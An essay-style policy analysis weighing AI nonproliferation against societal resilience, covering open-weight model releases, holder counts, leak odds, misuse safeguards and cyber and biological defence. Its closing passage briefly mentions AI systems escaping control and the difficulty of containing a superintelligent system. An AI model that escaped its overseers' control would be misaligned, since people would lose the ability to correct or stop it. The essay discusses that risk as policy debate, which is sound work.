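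### How long a lead lasts, and what it is worth

The two camps disagree less than they seem to about delaying the spread of AI models. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want to delay open releases by a year or two, which she could accept. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing before release could give defenders more time. But they estimate that public models trail the best ones by only a few months, and conclude that preparation is the urgent task.

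Delay is useful only if defenders use the extra time. Suppose every hospital in a country is vulnerable to a new kind of attack, attackers will get the tool for it in five months, and controls could delay that by another six months.

| Time defenders need to halve the number of exposed hospitals | Still exposed after 5 months | Still exposed after 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | under 1% |
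| 3 months | 31% | 8% |
| 2 years | 87% | 73% |
| they never start | 100% | 100% |

The extra six months protect almost a quarter of the hospitals if defenders work at a moderate pace. The time helps much less if they work very fast, because they hardly need it, or very slowly, because they get little done in it. The value of nonproliferation therefore depends on how well a government does the defensive work that critics of nonproliferation recommend.

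Kapoor and Narayanan are not hopeful about building resilience, because it needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American federal government is bad at providing, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. A supporter of nonproliferation could answer that slow governments need a longer delay before AI capabilities spread, but they would need several years, and the recent lag is far shorter.

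### How many holders there would be

A long delay is easier to imagine for a small group than for a company, if the group has to train its own model. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today, and the cost of matching it keeps halving every six and a half months, the rate older data suggested.

| What a group can spend on training | When it could match today's model |
|---|---|
| $10 million | in just under 2 years |
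| $1 million | in about 3½ years |
| $100,000 | in about 5½ years |
| $10,000 | in about 7 years |

A terrorist group with a million dollars would be years behind richer developers in building a capable model. But if any organisation that builds one earlier publishes the weights, the group has the model that day. Its delay therefore depends on how soon any richer developer, in any country, publishes. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open weights, and even paid access to capable models.

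Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so American law alone can't control their spread. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce the risks only if they target the right choke points. The export rules Beijing proposed in October have worried start-ups and research institutes abroad that depend on Chinese models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now.

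The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the NPT, which is a partly encouraging precedent for an agreement between rivals. One study in Hatz's review argues that they did so only after each could destroy the other and both saw an interest in keeping the bomb from anyone else. Washington and Beijing may share a similar interest in keeping AI from terrorists, an idea that American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue examine in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these steps include no inspections or enforcement and restrain neither side's AI work.

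Klyman and Piliero would ask governments to limit what they do with AI, since nobody can stop them from having it. They point to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and to the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Stealing a company's model weights for a competitor would break that promise. But by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it, and it doesn't bind groups that never agreed to it.

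Having fewer holders would still lower the chance of a leak. If each has a 5 per cent chance a year of its weights leaking, cutting their number from ten to two reduces the chance of at least one leak in three years from 79 per cent to about 26 per cent. But it would also create the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Two companies would control a technology on which economies depend, and outside researchers would have less chance to find faults in it.

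### Whether the dangerous part can be held back

Safeguards work only if a developer can tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is often impossible. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employee might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then to write a friendly email. Neither request is harmful by itself, and only the criminal's software combines them into an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defence where the email arrives, in spam filters and browsers.

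This is convincing for fraud but weaker for pathogens, where a single answer may be the part the attacker could not have worked out alone. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can also watch for patterns that one request would not reveal. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported the accounts.

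In contrasting AI with nuclear power, Klyman and Piliero overstate the divide between peaceful and military nuclear work, since the same plants can serve both. But nuclear inspectors have measurable thresholds to watch, while a model that helps chemists design drugs may help someone else make a nerve agent without crossing any such threshold.

Some proposals would therefore settle the question model by model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety, so that developers publish some models and restrict access to others. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate against theft and distillation, in exchange for publishing capable models on a regular schedule after independent tests. Pan and Cheng would tax AI products according to how much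 they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, as governments tax carbon, and give credits to companies that build tools for inspectors.

All three need a test that finds a dangerous ability before release. Toner mentions that this could fail if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Whether defence keeps up

The case for resilience is strongest in computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding software flaws outperformed human experts years ago and were free to everyone. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) recommends that the United States build AI that learns how a system normally behaves and steps in when something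 looks wrong.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down the biggest shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and small government offices to be at real risk now. A fix protects only the people who install it, and an open model has already turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

In biology defenders have fewer advantages, because a vaccine takes far longer than a software update. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments should screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. These supply controls resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group more than any restriction on model weights does. In biology, then, the camps disagree partly about whether to restrict the models or the physical supplies.

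A barrier at the DNA supplier works as long as laboratory work stays difficult. Early in 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which Toner took as a sign that the time to prepare had already begun. She doesn't promise that preparation will be enough, and she is pessimistic if several such threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and AI systems that escape control.

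Her argument does not cover the danger of AI systems escaping control, where she has less faith in adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that danger speculative but concede that some of their own advice, such as encouraging open releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They would follow the advice cautiously for now and be ready to change course, though nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published.
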